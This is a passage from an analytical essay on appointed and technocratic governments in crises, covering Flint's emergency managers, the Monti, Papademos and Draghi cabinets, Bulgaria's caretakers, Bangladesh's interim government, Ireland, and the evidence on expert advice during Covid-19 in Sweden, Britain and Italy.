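Snyder appointed a five-person task force, which reported in March 2016. It placed primary responsibility on the environmental regulators and blamed the health department for acting too slowly. It also held the managers responsible for the decisions to start and keep using the river, and the governor ultimately accountable for the managers and agencies he had chosen. Chris Kolb, a member of the task force, said that nobody could check the managers' decisions and that they were often finance experts who "don't know anything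 about public health". He thought somebody might have asked about corrosion control if there had been public debate. The ACLU of Michigan, which campaigned against the law, notes that a bipartisan committee of legislators and the state's civil rights commission also faulted the law.

It is hard to know whether an elected council would have avoided the disaster. Local politicians liked the original plan, and the regulators would presumably have given them the same bad advice. The council's vote suggests an elected government would have reversed the decision sooner, perhaps by seven months, but even that is uncertain because the councillors who voted to reverse it did not have to find the money.

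Residents' trust was still low years later. ABC News' *5 years after water crisis, Flint battles mistrust* (2019) reported that half of the residents in a survey still did not use their drinking water. The University of Michigan's *Notable Results* (2024) reported that, of 704 residents surveyed early that year, 24% said they never trusted local government to make decisions that were good for them, compared with 22% for the federal government and 17% for the state. If distrust simply reflected blame for the crisis, it should have been highest for the state. Without a similar survey from before 2014, we can't tell how much of this distrust the crisis caused. Losing the right to govern themselves may have contributed, but poisoned water would damage trust under any form of government.

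Distrust also made the recovery harder. In interviews for Bridge Michigan's *What Flint lost*, residents said they had lost faith in every level of government, and the agencies that had failed them were now running the recovery. Some did not trust the water filters that fire stations were handing out.

In a Michigan-wide survey of nearly 1,000 people, most blamed the governor or the state government for the crisis (Michigan Public, 2016). The share who rated Governor Snyder's performance as poor rose from 21% to 44% during the crisis, while trust in the state government rose slightly. Appointing the managers did not protect Snyder, although escaping blame for unpopular decisions is thought to be one reason parties appoint outsiders. Many voters may have seen the managers as his own people, whereas a technocratic cabinet usually depends on several parties that can blame each other.

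### Narrow tasks and visible results

The appointed officials who did well had a limited job and a number others could judge them by. A council can look up how much interest its city pays, and anyone can compare inflation with the central bank's target. Italian commissioners have wider powers, but they rarely make long-term decisions, the prefect who appoints them can read the accounts, and elected officials soon replace them.

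Flint's managers ran everything, including the water supply, but their task was to repair the city's finances. The formal models predict that an official judged on one goal will neglect the others, as happened in Flint. Savings appeared in the budget immediately, while the harm from lead could not be seen without testing. The governor could have overruled the managers, but he relied on reassurances from the same agencies that had made the mistake. A supervisor in that position needs a separate source of information.

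Not having to face voters had opposite effects in Italy and Flint. Italian commissioners could collect taxes that mayors were afraid to collect, while Ambrose could ignore months of complaints in Flint. The commissioners had little to learn from complaints about taxes, because they already knew that people dislike paying them, but Flint residents with foul-smelling tap water knew something that the managers did not. Models of pandering assume that officials know more than the public, which was not true in Flint on the question that mattered most.

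The same Michigan law produced a better result in Detroit, where the emergency manager Kevyn Orr took the city quickly through bankruptcy. The Michigan Public column suggests that Orr succeeded because he created some checks on himself and worked under intense public scrutiny. Another possible reason is that bankruptcy is a financial problem, and such managers know finance. Two cities are too few to show which explanation is right, but both explanations suggest giving appointed managers narrower powers and more supervision. The task force recommended giving managers better access to experts in fields such as public health, and letting residents and local officials appeal the managers' decisions.

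A technocratic cabinet with a broad mandate resembles Flint's managers more than it resembles a city treasurer, because it has to deal with health, schools and pensions as well as debt. But parliament can dismiss a technocratic prime minister at any time, while Flint's council could only pass a resolution.

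## Case histories of technocratic governments in crises

Individual cases show how parliament's power to dismiss a technocratic prime minister affects what the government can do. A case history can establish who proposed a reform, who resisted it and who gave way, but not what would have happened under a different government. The change in a statistic between a cabinet's first and last day therefore does not measure the cabinet's effect.

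### Mario Monti in Italy, November 2011 to April 2013

In the month Monti was appointed, lenders wanted 5.19 percentage points more interest on ten-year bonds from Italy than from Germany, a spread of 519 basis points, according to Culpepper (2014) in *The Political Economy of Unmediated Democracy*. Italy's public debt was about 121% of GDP, so paying an extra 5 points on all of it would have cost the state another 6% of GDP every year.

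Most of this debt was old. In *The policy response to macroeconomic and fiscal imbalances in Italy*, Bank of Italy economists Bassanetti, Bugamelli and colleagues (2014) argue that governments put off reform in the decade before 2008 partly because cheap credit and a building boom hid the need for it. In their simulation, a budget tighter by 1% of GDP in each year from 2001 to 2003 would have cut debt in 2007 from 103% of GDP to 93%, and lowered output by 1.6% to 2.6%. An elected government would have faced the lost output at once and left the benefit of lower debt to its successors.

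Monti's task was to reduce the spread between Italian and German bond yields, make Italian markets more competitive and restore the country's standing in Europe. About 90% of the members of both chambers supported the cabinet in its first confidence votes, and the Northern League was the main party opposed. *Super Mario 2* (Garzia and Karremans, 2021) reports that Monti had wanted party politicians in the cabinet, but the parties expected unpopular reforms and preferred to support the government from outside. This fits the explanation that parties use technocrats to avoid blame.

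**What passed.** In December 2011 parliament approved an emergency budget called Save Italy. Its most important part was a pension reform, which the government expected to save €5.4 billion by 2014 and more than €20 billion by 2020. The reform did three main things:

- It linked all workers' future pensions to the contributions they had paid, completing a change that began in 1995.
- It raised the pension age for women in private companies to 62, with further rises until it matched men's in 2018.
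- It stopped raising pensions above €1,400 a month in line with prices. Prices rose by 3.3% in 2012, so a pensioner on €1,500 a month lost the equivalent of about €50 a month within a year.

The budget also raised tax on petrol and restored a tax on owner-occupied homes. These taxes were easy to collect but took a larger share of income from poorer households. A tax on expensive cars, boats and aircraft was supposed to spread the burden more evenly, but eight months later it had raised €92 million of the €387 million the government had predicted.

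Monti shares the credit, or blame, for the cuts with Silvio Berlusconi's elected government. Bassanetti and colleagues count three packages in 2011, which together improved the budget by about 3% of GDP for 2012 and 4.7% for 2013. Berlusconi's government introduced two of them, in July and August. The increase in value-added tax that took effect under Monti also came from Berlusconi's government, which had delayed it because it feared voters' reaction.

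In early 2012 Monti's cabinet tried to open several protected trades to competition, but the effort stalled. Taxi drivers, lawyers and pharmacists called strikes. Berlusconi's party, which many of them voted for, reminded Monti that it held the balance of power in parliament, and each group won significant concessions.

The cabinet also tried to weaken article 18 of the labour code, which required firms with more than 15 workers to take back anyone they had dismissed unfairly. It first said it would proceed without the unions' agreement. After lobbying by the unions and the centre-left Democratic Party, it softened the bill so that courts could still order a firm to take back a worker if its economic reasons for the dismissal were implausible. The change angered employers and did not satisfy the unions. Local politicians blocked a plan to abolish provincial governments, and Berlusconi's party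 weakened an anti-corruption law.

The cabinet also made a serious technical mistake. Some workers had agreed to retire early under the old pension rules, and the new rules left them with neither a job nor a pension. The government first put their number at 65,000, but the state social security agency later estimated 390,000. Culpepper says this damaged the cabinet's claim to competence. Negotiations with the unions might have exposed the error sooner, since the unions represented many of these workers and put the number at 400,000.

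Monti's reforms can be called stalled when measured against his ambitions, but Bassanetti and colleagues give his cabinet more credit. They list a stronger competition authority, a new transport regulator and specialised courts for company disputes. They also cite an OECD estimate that fully implementing the reforms would raise output by about 5% over ten years, though many of the laws still needed detailed regulations before they could take full effect.

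**Why the cuts passed and the other reforms did not.** Culpepper's explanation is that Monti governed through "unmediated democracy", in which neither a governing party nor broad groups such as unions and employers worked to win people over to the reforms. Parties voted for Save Italy because they feared the bond markets, and their support weakened as that fear eased. It was also hard for Monti to argue that issuing more taxi licences would narrow the spread between Italian and German bond yields.

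Italy's earlier cabinets of experts had worked differently from Monti's. Dini's labour minister offered the unions non-stop meetings over the 1995 pension reform, and their support helped it pass. Monti listened to unions and employers but refused to let them help write policy, saying the country could not afford it. Culpepper doubts that Monti could have copied Dini's approach, because by 2011 the unions were smaller, older and more divided.

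The account of who blocked what is persuasive, but its explanation, Monti's lack of allies, is harder to test. The cuts came at the height of the panic and most of the other reforms came later, so the easing of the emergency alone might explain the difference. The reforms also differ in kind. A petrol tax costs everyone a little, while a new taxi licence costs existing drivers a lot, so drivers have much more reason to organise, and elected governments face the same problem.

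**Effects of Monti and the central bank on the spread.** The spread fell from 519 points in November 2011 to 322 in March 2012. But in December and February the European Central Bank (ECB) lent banks about €1 trillion for three years, and Italian banks used some of this money to buy their government's bonds. By July the spread was above 500 again, although Save Italy was in force and Monti was still prime minister.

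On 26 July 2012 the ECB's president, Mario Draghi, promised to do "whatever it takes" to preserve the euro. Bruegel, a Brussels research institute, notes that yields fell sharply before the bank had bought anything. On 6 September the ECB announced that it could buy unlimited amounts of a troubled country's bonds if the country accepted conditions. The Italian news site FIRSTonline reported that the Italian spread fell to 383 basis points that day, its lowest since May.

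Spain elected a new party government in the same month that Monti was appointed. Its spread also eased in the winter, rose above 600 basis points in July 2012 and fell after Draghi's promise. Spain's banking crisis, which Italy did not share, may explain its higher peak, but the similar timing suggests that much of the movement in both countries' spreads had little to do with who governed.

The best evidence that Monti made some difference comes from *Fiscal Policy Announcements of Italian Governments and Spread Reaction* (Falagiarda and Gregori, 2014). They classified ministers' public statements on the budget from 2009 to 2013 by whether each should raise or lower the spread, then compared these classifications with the spread's daily movements, allowing for ECB measures, general market turmoil and news from Greece. Statements by Monti's ministers moved the spread in the expected direction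 by about 5 to 6 points each, while those by the party cabinets before and after had no detectable effect.

If all 57 statements by Monti's ministers had lowered the spread and none of the effects had faded, the total reduction would have been about 300 points. The true total must be smaller, because some statements were neutral and others raised the spread. The effect was also larger after December 2012, when Monti had lost his majority and could pass very little, which is odd if investors were reacting to the laws they expected.

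Monti's cabinet probably helped to calm lenders in its first months, but the lasting fall in Italy's borrowing costs began with the ECB's promise. The ECB might have found this promise harder to make if Italy had not already cut its deficit, although no study has tested this.

Italy went through a long recession while Monti governed. The IMF (2013) published these figures in September of that year, so those for 2013 are forecasts.

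| Italy | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in output | 0.4% | −2.4% | −1.8% |
| Unemployment | 8.4% | 10.7% | 12.5% |
| Budget deficit (share of GDP) | 3.7% | 2.9% | 3.2% |
| Public debt (share of GDP) | 120.8% | 127.0% | 132.3% |

The deficit fell far enough for Italy to leave the European Union's procedure for countries that borrow too much, but debt still rose as a share of GDP. In 2012, GDP measured in euros shrank by about 1%, which by itself raised the ratio from 120.8% to about 122%. The year's deficit added 3 points, and much of the remaining 2-point increase came from Italy's contribution to rescue loans for other euro countries.

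The cuts caused part of the recession. Bassanetti and colleagues cite an estimate that budget tightening reduced output over 2012 and 2013 by 2.3 points and that the high spread reduced it by another 1.3. They believe the tightening prevented something much worse, but they are Bank of Italy economists, and the Bank had been calling for lower debt for years, so they are not neutral. In *ECB unconventional monetary policy and the Italian economy*, Casiraghi, Gaiotti and colleagues (2016) estimate that the ECB's measures added 2.7 points to growth over the same two years, about as much as the tightening took away.

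In its *2012 Article IV Consultation with Italy*, the IMF expected a surplus of more than 4% of GDP before interest payments by 2013. The government's target for that year turned out to be 2.4%. Berlusconi's party withdrew its support in December 2012, and Monti resigned after parliament passed the next budget. The cabinet stayed on until 27 April 2013, when the spread was a little under 300 points.

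### Lucas Papademos in Greece, November 2011 to May 2012

Greece could no longer borrow from private lenders and had to repay more than €14 billion in bonds on 20 March 2012. Papademos's cabinet had a narrow mandate. According to *Great Uncertainty just one Month before the next Greek General Elections* (Deloy and Galitopoulou, 2012), it had to complete a write-off of part of the debt and secure a second rescue loan, and its spokesman said it should finish by 12 April.

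The socialists, the conservative New Democracy and the far-right LAOS supported the government, which won its first confidence vote by 255 to 38, as DW's *Austerity administration* (2011) reported. Culpepper notes that 12 of its 18 ministers, including the finance minister, Evangelos Venizelos, had served in the previous socialist cabinet.

In February 2012 Greece's parliament passed the cuts that lenders demanded, including a 22% reduction in the minimum wage. The LAOS party left the government over the cuts, and the two big parties expelled more than 40 members of parliament who refused to vote for them. Nine days after the vote, the euro area's finance ministers agreed to the second rescue. According to ELIAMEP, a Greek research institute, it included €130 billion in aid and a 53.5% cut in the face value of privately held debt.

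For every €100 that Greece owed, the debt exchange gave bondholders €31.50 in new long-term Greek bonds and €15 in notes from the euro area's rescue fund, which were almost as good as cash. Most of the old bonds were under Greek law, so parliament could change their terms. A new law bound every holder of these bonds if holders of two-thirds of the value voted in favour. Investors exchanged about €199 billion of bonds, which cut the debt by about €107 billion.

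Zettelmeyer, Trebesch and Gulati (2013), in *The Greek Debt Restructuring*, find that the debt relief exceeded half of Greece's GDP in 2012 and caused very little financial disruption. But they think its timing and design cost Greece money, exposed European taxpayers to a large risk and were too generous to investors who refused to take part. Holders of about €6 billion of bonds, mostly under foreign law, stayed out of the exchange. Greece paid some of them in full, a total of €435 million, on 15 May 2012, just before Papademos left office.

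The relief reduced the debt ratio much less than its size suggests. Debt was about 170% of GDP at the end of 2011 and still about 160% a year later, because the state borrowed to rescue banks that had lost money in the exchange and output fell by about 7%. Unemployment rose from about 21% to 24% in the six months that Papademos governed. His government made little progress on privatisation or on improving tax collection.

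Papademos did what his mandate required, but others made the main decisions, so his expertise did not determine the policy. Euro area leaders had agreed on a 50% cut in privately held Greek debt in October 2011, and a party politician ran the finance ministry throughout. Papademos had even argued against a forced restructuring shortly before taking office. His contribution was probably to give rival parties a prime minister they could all serve under for a few months. His background in central banking may also have reassured lenders.

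### Mario Draghi in Italy, February 2021 to October 2022

Draghi, by then retired from the ECB, took over after a coalition collapsed during the Covid-19 pandemic. Italy's output had fallen by about 9% in 2020. President Sergio Mattarella asked all the parties to support a government that would run the vaccination campaign and plan how to spend the more than €190 billion in grants and loans that the European Union's recovery fund offered Italy.

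Brothers of Italy was the only large party to stay in opposition to Draghi's government, and the others took cabinet posts. Garzia and Karremans count 15 partisan ministers and 8 technocrats, whose ministries included finance and justice. Improta (2021), in *Inside Technocracy*, puts the technocrats' share at 37.5%, compared with 100% under Monti. By McDonnell and Valbruzzi's definition, Draghi's government was therefore technocrat-led rather than technocratic.

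Garzia and Karremans attribute the parties' different behaviour to the money available to each government. Monti had to take resources from voters, while Draghi had resources to hand out, and parties wanted to claim credit for them. Seeking credit is the counterpart of avoiding blame, so this supports the blame explanation, although two cabinets in one country cannot prove it.

The fund paid in instalments, each of which depended on Italy meeting agreed targets. This gave Draghi outside pressure similar to what bond markets had given Monti. Parliament passed reforms of the civil and criminal courts in 2021, and the government met its 51 targets for that year and 45 more for the first half of 2022. Most of these early targets were for laws and plans, and spending on projects fell well behind schedule.

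Familiar reforms stalled under Draghi. Taxi drivers went on strike again, and in July 2022 the parties removed the taxi clause from a competition bill. A tax reform got stuck in parliament, partly over a plan to update the register of property values. Draghi criticised a subsidy that paid homeowners 110% of renovation costs, but the parties supporting his government defended it. He gave parties a much larger role in cabinet than Monti had, and he had money to spend, but he still could not open the taxi trade to competition. This suggests that Monti's isolation was not the only reason for the failure in 2012.

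Three parties withheld their support in a confidence vote in July 2022. Draghi resigned the next day and stayed on as caretaker until 22 October. Unemployment had fallen from about 10% to 8%, and debt from about 155% of GDP in 2020 to about 140% in 2022, helped by the recovery after lockdown and by high inflation. The spread, however, rose from just under 100 points to about 230. Few people blame Draghi for that, since the ECB had stopped its bond purchases and begun to raise interest rates. Crediting Monti for a spread that fell with the ECB's help calls for the same caution.

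### Bulgaria's caretaker cabinets, 2021 to 2023

Bulgaria's problem was political deadlock, with five parliamentary elections between April 2021 and April 2023, most of which produced no lasting majority. When parliament could not form a government, President Rumen Radev appointed a caretaker cabinet to govern until the next election. Stefan Yanev, a former general, led two of these cabinets from May to December 2021, and Galab Donev, a labour official, led two more from August 2022 to June 2023.

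Bulgaria's Yanev and Donev cabinets did not need a vote of confidence, and only the president could dismiss them. Their formal task was limited, but they governed for about 17 months in all, during the pandemic and the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine. In September 2021 parliament passed the Yanev cabinet's revision of the budget. Under Donev, parliament never adopted a full budget for 2023, and the finance minister dropped the January 2024 target for joining the euro.

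*The Impact of Bulgarian Caretaker Governments* (Beev and Nedelcheva, 2025) compared the economy under these cabinets with earlier trends and concluded that it followed the course that party governments had set. In the second quarter of 2021, when Yanev took over, output was 7.4% higher than in the same quarter of 2020, during lockdown, but only 0.9% higher than in the previous quarter. The budget deficit fell from 3.9% of GDP in 2021 to 1.9% in 2023, and debt stayed below 24% of GDP.

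Beev and Nedelcheva also tried to estimate what would have happened without the caretakers by building an artificial Bulgaria out of data from similar countries. This method works only if the artificial country closely resembles the real one before the caretakers take office. Theirs was already 25% richer per person in 2018, so the later gap between the two can't be used to measure the caretakers' effect. Beev and Nedelcheva acknowledge that they lacked the software to apply the method properly and would need more countries.

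Caretaker governments are a poor test of expertise, so the Bulgarian case is more informative about accountability. The president could govern for long periods through ministers parliament had not chosen, and in December 2023 parliament amended the constitution to restrict whom a president could appoint as caretaker prime minister.

### Muhammad Yunus in Bangladesh, August 2024 to February 2026

Bangladesh's interim government had even less connection to an elected parliament. In August 2024, after security forces had killed hundreds of protesters, Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina fled the country and the president dissolved parliament. Student leaders proposed Yunus, an economist who had won the Nobel Peace Prize for providing small loans to poor people, to lead the interim government. His cabinet included former officials, lawyers, campaigners and some of the students, so expertise was only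 one reason for appointment.

Yunus had to restore order, reform the state and hold an election, whose date was not fixed at first. With no parliament, the government ruled by ordinance. It depended on the tolerance of the army, the students and the parties that had opposed Hasina.

The economic part of the crisis was technical. Inflation was close to 12%, foreign currency reserves had fallen to about $20 billion, and well-connected borrowers had drained several banks. The government chose Ahsan Mansur, a former IMF economist, to run the central bank. He raised interest rates, replaced the boards of failing banks and let the exchange rate move more freely. A plan to split the tax authority in two met the same kind of resistance as Monti's reforms. Tax officials went on strike in 2025, and the government postponed the change.

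By the time Yunus left office, after an election in February 2026, inflation was between 8% and 9% and reserves were above $28 billion. Growth had slowed from 4.2% in the financial year before he took over to about 3.5% in the next. Bad loans rose from about an eighth of all bank lending to more than a third, but much of the increase came from banks reporting losses they had previously hidden, so it is a poor measure of the new government's performance.

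The government's political record is more troubling. In May 2025 it banned all activities by Hasina's party, the Awami League, so the party could not stand in the election. Many Bangladeshis supported the ban because of the killings. But an unelected government had kept one of the country's largest parties off the ballot. Its economic expertise could not justify that decision, and there was no parliament to overturn it.

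### Ireland's adjustment under elected parties

Ireland had to make cuts on a similar scale without a technocratic government. Its banks had collapsed after a property boom, and in late 2010 it accepted €67.5 billion in loans from European governments and the IMF. Voters removed the governing party, Fianna Fáil, in February 2011. Fine Gael and Labour formed a coalition with more than two-thirds of the seats and a mandate to complete the rescue programme and win better terms.

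The coalition kept to the programme's targets. Excluding the cost of bank rescues, the deficit fell from about 11% of GDP in 2010 to about 6% in 2013. Ten-year bond yields fell from a peak of around 14% in July 2011 to about 3.5% when the programme ended in December 2013. Unemployment fell from about 15% to 12%, partly because many people emigrated. Ireland also benefited from the ECB's promise and from a cut in the interest on its rescue loans, so, as with Monti, the fall in yields can't automatically be credited to its elected government.

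Irish ministers negotiated with unions. The previous government had promised public sector workers no further pay cuts and no compulsory redundancies in return for cooperation with reform, and the coalition kept most of that bargain until it negotiated a new one in 2013. Large strikes were rare. This supports Culpepper's view that organised allies make cuts easier to carry out.

The coalition had less success with protected professions. It published a bill to regulate lawyers in 2011, as the lenders had asked, but the bill had still not become law when the programme ended. Despite a huge majority, outside pressure and cooperative unions, the government had the same trouble with lawyers as Monti. Social support may help a government impose broad sacrifices, but it does less to overcome resistance from a small group that stands to lose a lot.

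Ireland's elected parties carried out a severe adjustment, but it is less certain that Italy's could have. In *The Democracy of European Fiscal Consolidation*, a master's thesis comparing Ireland, Italy and Greece, Pipal (2015) argues that budget cuts are easier in more liberal market economies, such as Ireland's, because their institutions need less change. Ireland also exported much more of its output, so foreign demand could replace some of the spending that the government cut.

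Irish voters had just replaced the politicians they blamed for the crisis, so the new government could also claim a mandate of its own. Italy gave up that advantage when its president chose Monti over an early election. But a campaign in the winter of 2011 would have left Italy for months without a government able to pass a budget, while lenders were demanding record interest. Spain took that risk. It was already campaigning when its spread surged, and it went ahead with the election. Its borrowing costs then moved much like Italy's. Nobody can know whether lenders would have been as patient with Italy, whose debt was much larger.

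## Evidence from the Covid-19 pandemic

In 2020 almost every government faced the same technical crisis. That removes part of the selection problem, because the virus reached countries regardless of who governed them. The pandemic is still an imperfect test, because very few countries had a technocrat as prime minister when it began. Most of the evidence is therefore about elected leaders and how they used experts. Countries also differed in the age of their populations, in when the virus arrived and in how much their citizens trusted one another.

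### Counting the dead

The usual measure is excess mortality, the percentage by which deaths exceed the normal number for that time of year. If 1,000 people would normally die in a given week and 1,100 do, excess mortality is 10%.

In a 2023 analysis for the OECD, James gives reported Covid death rates from under 1,000 per million people in countries such as Japan and Norway to over 3,500 in the Czech Republic, Hungary and Slovakia. These rates are hard to compare because countries tested different shares of their people and recorded causes of death differently. Lindström (2025), in *Sweden’s excess mortality in 2020–2022 and reporting in the media*, notes that excess mortality is less affected by such misclassification. It also includes people who died because hospitals were full, and it is lower where distancing prevented deaths from flu.

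Excess mortality depends on an estimate of the normal number of deaths. If deaths in an ageing country were already rising by 1% a year, the average of the previous five years would be about 3% too low, and the country would seem to have 3% excess mortality in a normal year. In a country where deaths were falling, the same method would hide some of the excess deaths. Small differences between countries therefore mean little. Excess mortality is the fairest measure of the harm a country suffered, but a government's figure can be worse just because the virus arrived earlier.

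### Populist governments, trust and preparedness

Populist leaders often attack scientists, so their record is an indirect test of whether listening to experts helps. *Populism and COVID-19* (Bayerlein, Boese and colleagues, 2021) compared 42 countries week by week in 2020. Eleven had populist governments, including the United States, Brazil, Britain and Poland. Excess mortality averaged 17.6% under populists and 8.2% elsewhere. After adjustments for wealth, health care, age, inequality and other differences, the gap was still about 7 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 6 points.

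The explanation for the gap is less certain. Bayerlein and colleagues argue that populists did less to contain the virus and that their citizens took fewer precautions. But populist governments scored higher than others on the standard index of government responses. They scored lower only after the researchers subtracted a measure of how far each government had violated democratic standards, on the grounds that some had used the emergency to gain power. Mobility was also about the same under populists as elsewhere, and differed only after the researchers multiplied it by the share of Covid tests that were positive. A high share of positive tests means the virus is widespread, so this measure would be correlated with more deaths even if mobility had no effect. Bayerlein and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say their design shows correlations, not causes.

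*Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, *Lancet*, 2022) covers 177 countries up to September 2021. It estimates how many people had caught the virus and what share of them had died, and adjusts both figures for conditions that governments cannot quickly change, such as age, altitude and income. It then tests 28 possible explanations for the remaining differences between countries, one at a time.

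Before the pandemic, international experts scored countries on their preparedness, but these scores had no meaningful link with infections or with the share of infected people who died. Countries with less corruption and more trust in government and between people had fewer infections. If the link with trust is causal, raising every country to at least Denmark's level of trust in government would have cut infections worldwide by about 13%, and doing the same for trust between people would have cut them by about 40%. Trust was also associated with higher vaccination rates in richer countries.

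There are good reasons not to take these percentages literally. Some of the trust data date from 2020 and 2021, when a government's handling of the virus could already have affected the answers. Bollyky and colleagues also tested each explanation separately, so the link with trust may reflect something else, such as corruption or inequality, which tend to be higher in countries where people distrust each other. But in *Covid-19*, Casey (2023) looked at Covid deaths in mainly advanced countries and also found that trust in government and between people went with better results, with little sign that authoritarian governments had done better than high-trust societies.

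If trust helps to contain an epidemic, a cabinet that citizens did not choose may start at a disadvantage even when its ministers understand the disease. The studies could not test this because too few such cabinets were in office.

### Leaders and ministers with scientific training

A leader's education is easier to measure than their respect for evidence. Forster and Heinzel (2021), in *Reacting, fast and slow*, counted the days between the first reported case and the first compulsory restriction in 163 countries, 26 of which had a leader with a doctorate. Overall, these 26 countries reacted no faster or slower than the others, but they did react faster if the virus reached them early, when nobody knew how serious it was. Their estimated lead was about 28 days if their first case came four weeks after China's, and about 11 days if it came eight weeks after. From mid-March the difference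 disappeared, presumably because governments could copy each other.

A doctorate in any subject counted, including the one in law held by China's president, Xi Jinping, so the result is about academic training in general, not medical knowledge. Nearly all these leaders were politicians. The study measured speed, not deaths. Joachim Wehner and Mark Hallerberg, whose research on 169 leaders the Hertie School summarised, warn against drawing conclusions about leaders' traits from a few famous cases. Commentators often credited Angela Merkel's background in physics for Germany's good start.

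The closest evidence on medical knowledge comes from China. Li, Lai and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Professionalism in Response to the COVID-19 Pandemic*, examined 294 cities up to the end of February 2020. Their summary for IZA World of Labor (2021) reports that cities had about 18% fewer infections per million people if anyone in the leadership had worked or trained in medicine or public health. Where the party secretary, the most powerful local official, had this background, infections were 82% lower and the city closed off its neighbourhoods about three days sooner. But only 3.3% of top officials had such a background. If that share applies to party secretaries, the 82% figure is based on about ten people.

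Nobody seems to have compared Covid deaths under health ministers with and without medical training. Studies of earlier years give doctors a mixed record:

- Antonini, Costa-Font and colleagues (2026), in *Do medical health ministers make different health system choices?*, covered OECD countries over 21 years. Ministers who were doctors spent 11% to 14% more on prevention, such as vaccines, without raising total health spending, and there was some evidence that fewer people died.
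- *Are Doctors Better Health Ministers?* covered German state ministers from 1955 to 2017. Doctors in the post expanded hospitals and hired more physicians but treated few extra patients, so productivity grew more slowly. The main beneficiaries were other doctors.

The Czech Republic shows why a comparison would be difficult. Between September 2020 and May 2021 it had three health ministers who were doctors, the first being the epidemiologist Roman Prymula, and its death rate was among the highest in Europe. But Prymula took over when infections were already rising fast, and the prime minister, Andrej Babiš, dismissed him within weeks, after a newspaper photographed him leaving a restaurant that should have been closed. Guasti and Buštíková (2020), in *Varieties of Technocratic Populism around the World*, describe leaders like Babiš as technocratic populists, who claim to serve ordinary people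 through expertise. They argue that such leaders use popular experts to boost their own appeal and replace unpopular ones. An expert in that position cannot easily recommend measures that voters dislike.

Taiwan's elected government gave experts a much larger role. According to Policy Forum, a task force with public health and medical backgrounds kept the island almost free of local infections for nearly 16 months. An outbreak followed a series of mistakes in April 2021, when the authorities had just shortened quarantine for airline crews and hardly anyone was vaccinated. Even so, Taiwan had recorded fewer than 800 deaths when it brought the outbreak under control.

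### Sweden, where an expert agency led

Sweden went furthest in leaving decisions to a standing expert body. Its Public Health Agency preferred advice to compulsion, and ministers largely followed its recommendations. Shops, restaurants and schools for younger children stayed open. By Forster and Heinzel's coding, Sweden introduced its first compulsory restriction 58 days after its first case, the longest delay of any country in their data.

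Sweden's results in 2020 were poor by Nordic standards. *Sweden's 2020 death spike lower than much of Europe, data shows*, a Reuters report, put excess mortality at 7.7% in Sweden, 1.5% in Denmark, 1% in Finland and zero in Norway. Spain and Belgium, which had several strict lockdowns, had 18.1% and 16.2%. *Mortality in Norway and Sweden during the COVID-19 pandemic 2020* (2023) gives 9,737 Covid deaths in Sweden that year and 477 in Norway. Sweden has about twice as many people, so its Covid death rate was roughly ten times Norway's.

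However, Preben Aavitsland of the Norwegian Institute of Public Health told The Local (2023) that most methods put Sweden and its Nordic neighbours among the European countries with the lowest excess mortality for 2020–2022 as a whole. Sweden's neighbours had more of their deaths later, after they had lifted restrictions. Many of the Swedes who died in 2020 were old and frail, and some would have died within the next two years anyway. A three-year total does not count these as excess deaths, although those people may have lost a year or two of life, so it understates the harm done by Sweden's first wave.

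The government appointed a commission to judge the response. The final report of Sweden's Corona Commission (2022) agreed that relying mainly on voluntary advice was right, because it left people with more freedom, and that keeping schools open for younger children was right too. It doubted that long or repeated lockdowns were necessary. But it found that measures in February and March 2020 were too few and too late. In its view, Sweden should have:

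- asked people returning from skiing holidays in the Alps to stay at home for at least a week;
- temporarily banned entry to the country by mid-March;
- temporarily closed indoor meeting places such as restaurants and shopping centres in mid-March.

The agency had counted on shielding old people while the virus spread among others, which the Commission called more of a hope than a plan. The virus got into many care homes.

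The Commission compared the health response with the economic response. Ministers and the central bank supported firms and households before they knew exactly who needed help, accepting some waste in order to act quickly, while the disease experts waited for evidence. The Commission thought the experts should have acted like a fire service, which sends extra engines to a possible large fire and calls some back if they are not needed. Scientists learn to withhold judgement until the data are good, but in an epidemic the delay can do harm.

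The Commission also blamed ministers for depending too heavily on one agency, whose director-general alone was ultimately responsible for its assessments. In July 2020 the ministers accepted three scenarios meant to cover a whole year, and they did not ask for regular updates until late November. Michigan's governor made a similar mistake in Flint when he relied on the regulators who had approved the water.

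Expert leadership did not have to mean a slow response. In Norway, the Directorate of Health, also an expert body, formally ordered the closures of 12 March 2020. In Denmark, the prime minister closed schools although the health authority had not recommended it. Both countries acted quickly and had far fewer deaths than Sweden in the first year, so the timing of the decision seems to have mattered more than who made it.

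### Britain, where ministers decided on scientists' advice

British ministers made the decisions themselves and took advice from the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE). They often said they were following the science. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, led by the retired judge Heather Hallett, published its report on political decision-making in November 2025 and summed up the response as "too little, too late".

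The Inquiry called February 2020 a lost month. Ministers had believed assurances that the country was well prepared, and neither they nor their advisers acted with enough urgency. Some delayed because they feared the public would tire of restrictions, an idea the Inquiry found had no basis in behavioural science. The prime minister, Boris Johnson, ordered a lockdown on 23 March. The Inquiry cited modelling which suggested that a lockdown one week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England, nearly half of those in the first wave. It added that tougher measures even earlier might have made a full lockdown unnecessary.

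The figure of 23,000 depends on how much of the fall in infections was due to the lockdown order itself, since people may already have been staying at home. In Sweden, mobile phone data show that movement dropped sharply even before the authorities asked people to work from home, according to the Corona Commission's second interim report (2021).

The Inquiry's view of the advisers was mostly favourable. It found that SAGE had produced good advice very quickly, but that the government had never clearly told SAGE its aims. Scientists can work out how to keep hospitals from overflowing or how to minimise deaths, but the two aims call for different measures.

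In autumn 2020, ministers rejected clear scientific advice. SAGE recommended considering a short lockdown on 21 September, but Johnson repeatedly changed his mind, and England's second lockdown began on 5 November. The Inquiry concluded that an earlier lockdown might have made the November one shorter or even unnecessary. It also described a toxic and chaotic culture at the centre of government. That summer, the Treasury had subsidised restaurant meals without consulting the scientific advisers.

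Britain's experience therefore gives some support to each side. In March, experts and ministers were both slow, so handing power to the experts would probably not have saved many lives. In September it might have, although SAGE's job was to consider the virus, while Johnson also had to consider the businesses that a lockdown would close.

### Italy's vaccination campaign under Draghi

Italy's change of government in the middle of the pandemic is the closest thing to a test of a technocratic prime minister. When Draghi took office in February 2021, vaccination had been under way for seven weeks and was going slowly. Some regions had given early doses to lawyers and university staff while many people over 80 were still waiting. Draghi kept the health minister, Roberto Speranza, a party politician, but put an army logistics specialist, General Francesco Paolo Figliuolo, in charge of the campaign.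 Figliuolo told the regions to vaccinate by age and set a target of 500,000 doses a day, which Italy reached at the end of April.

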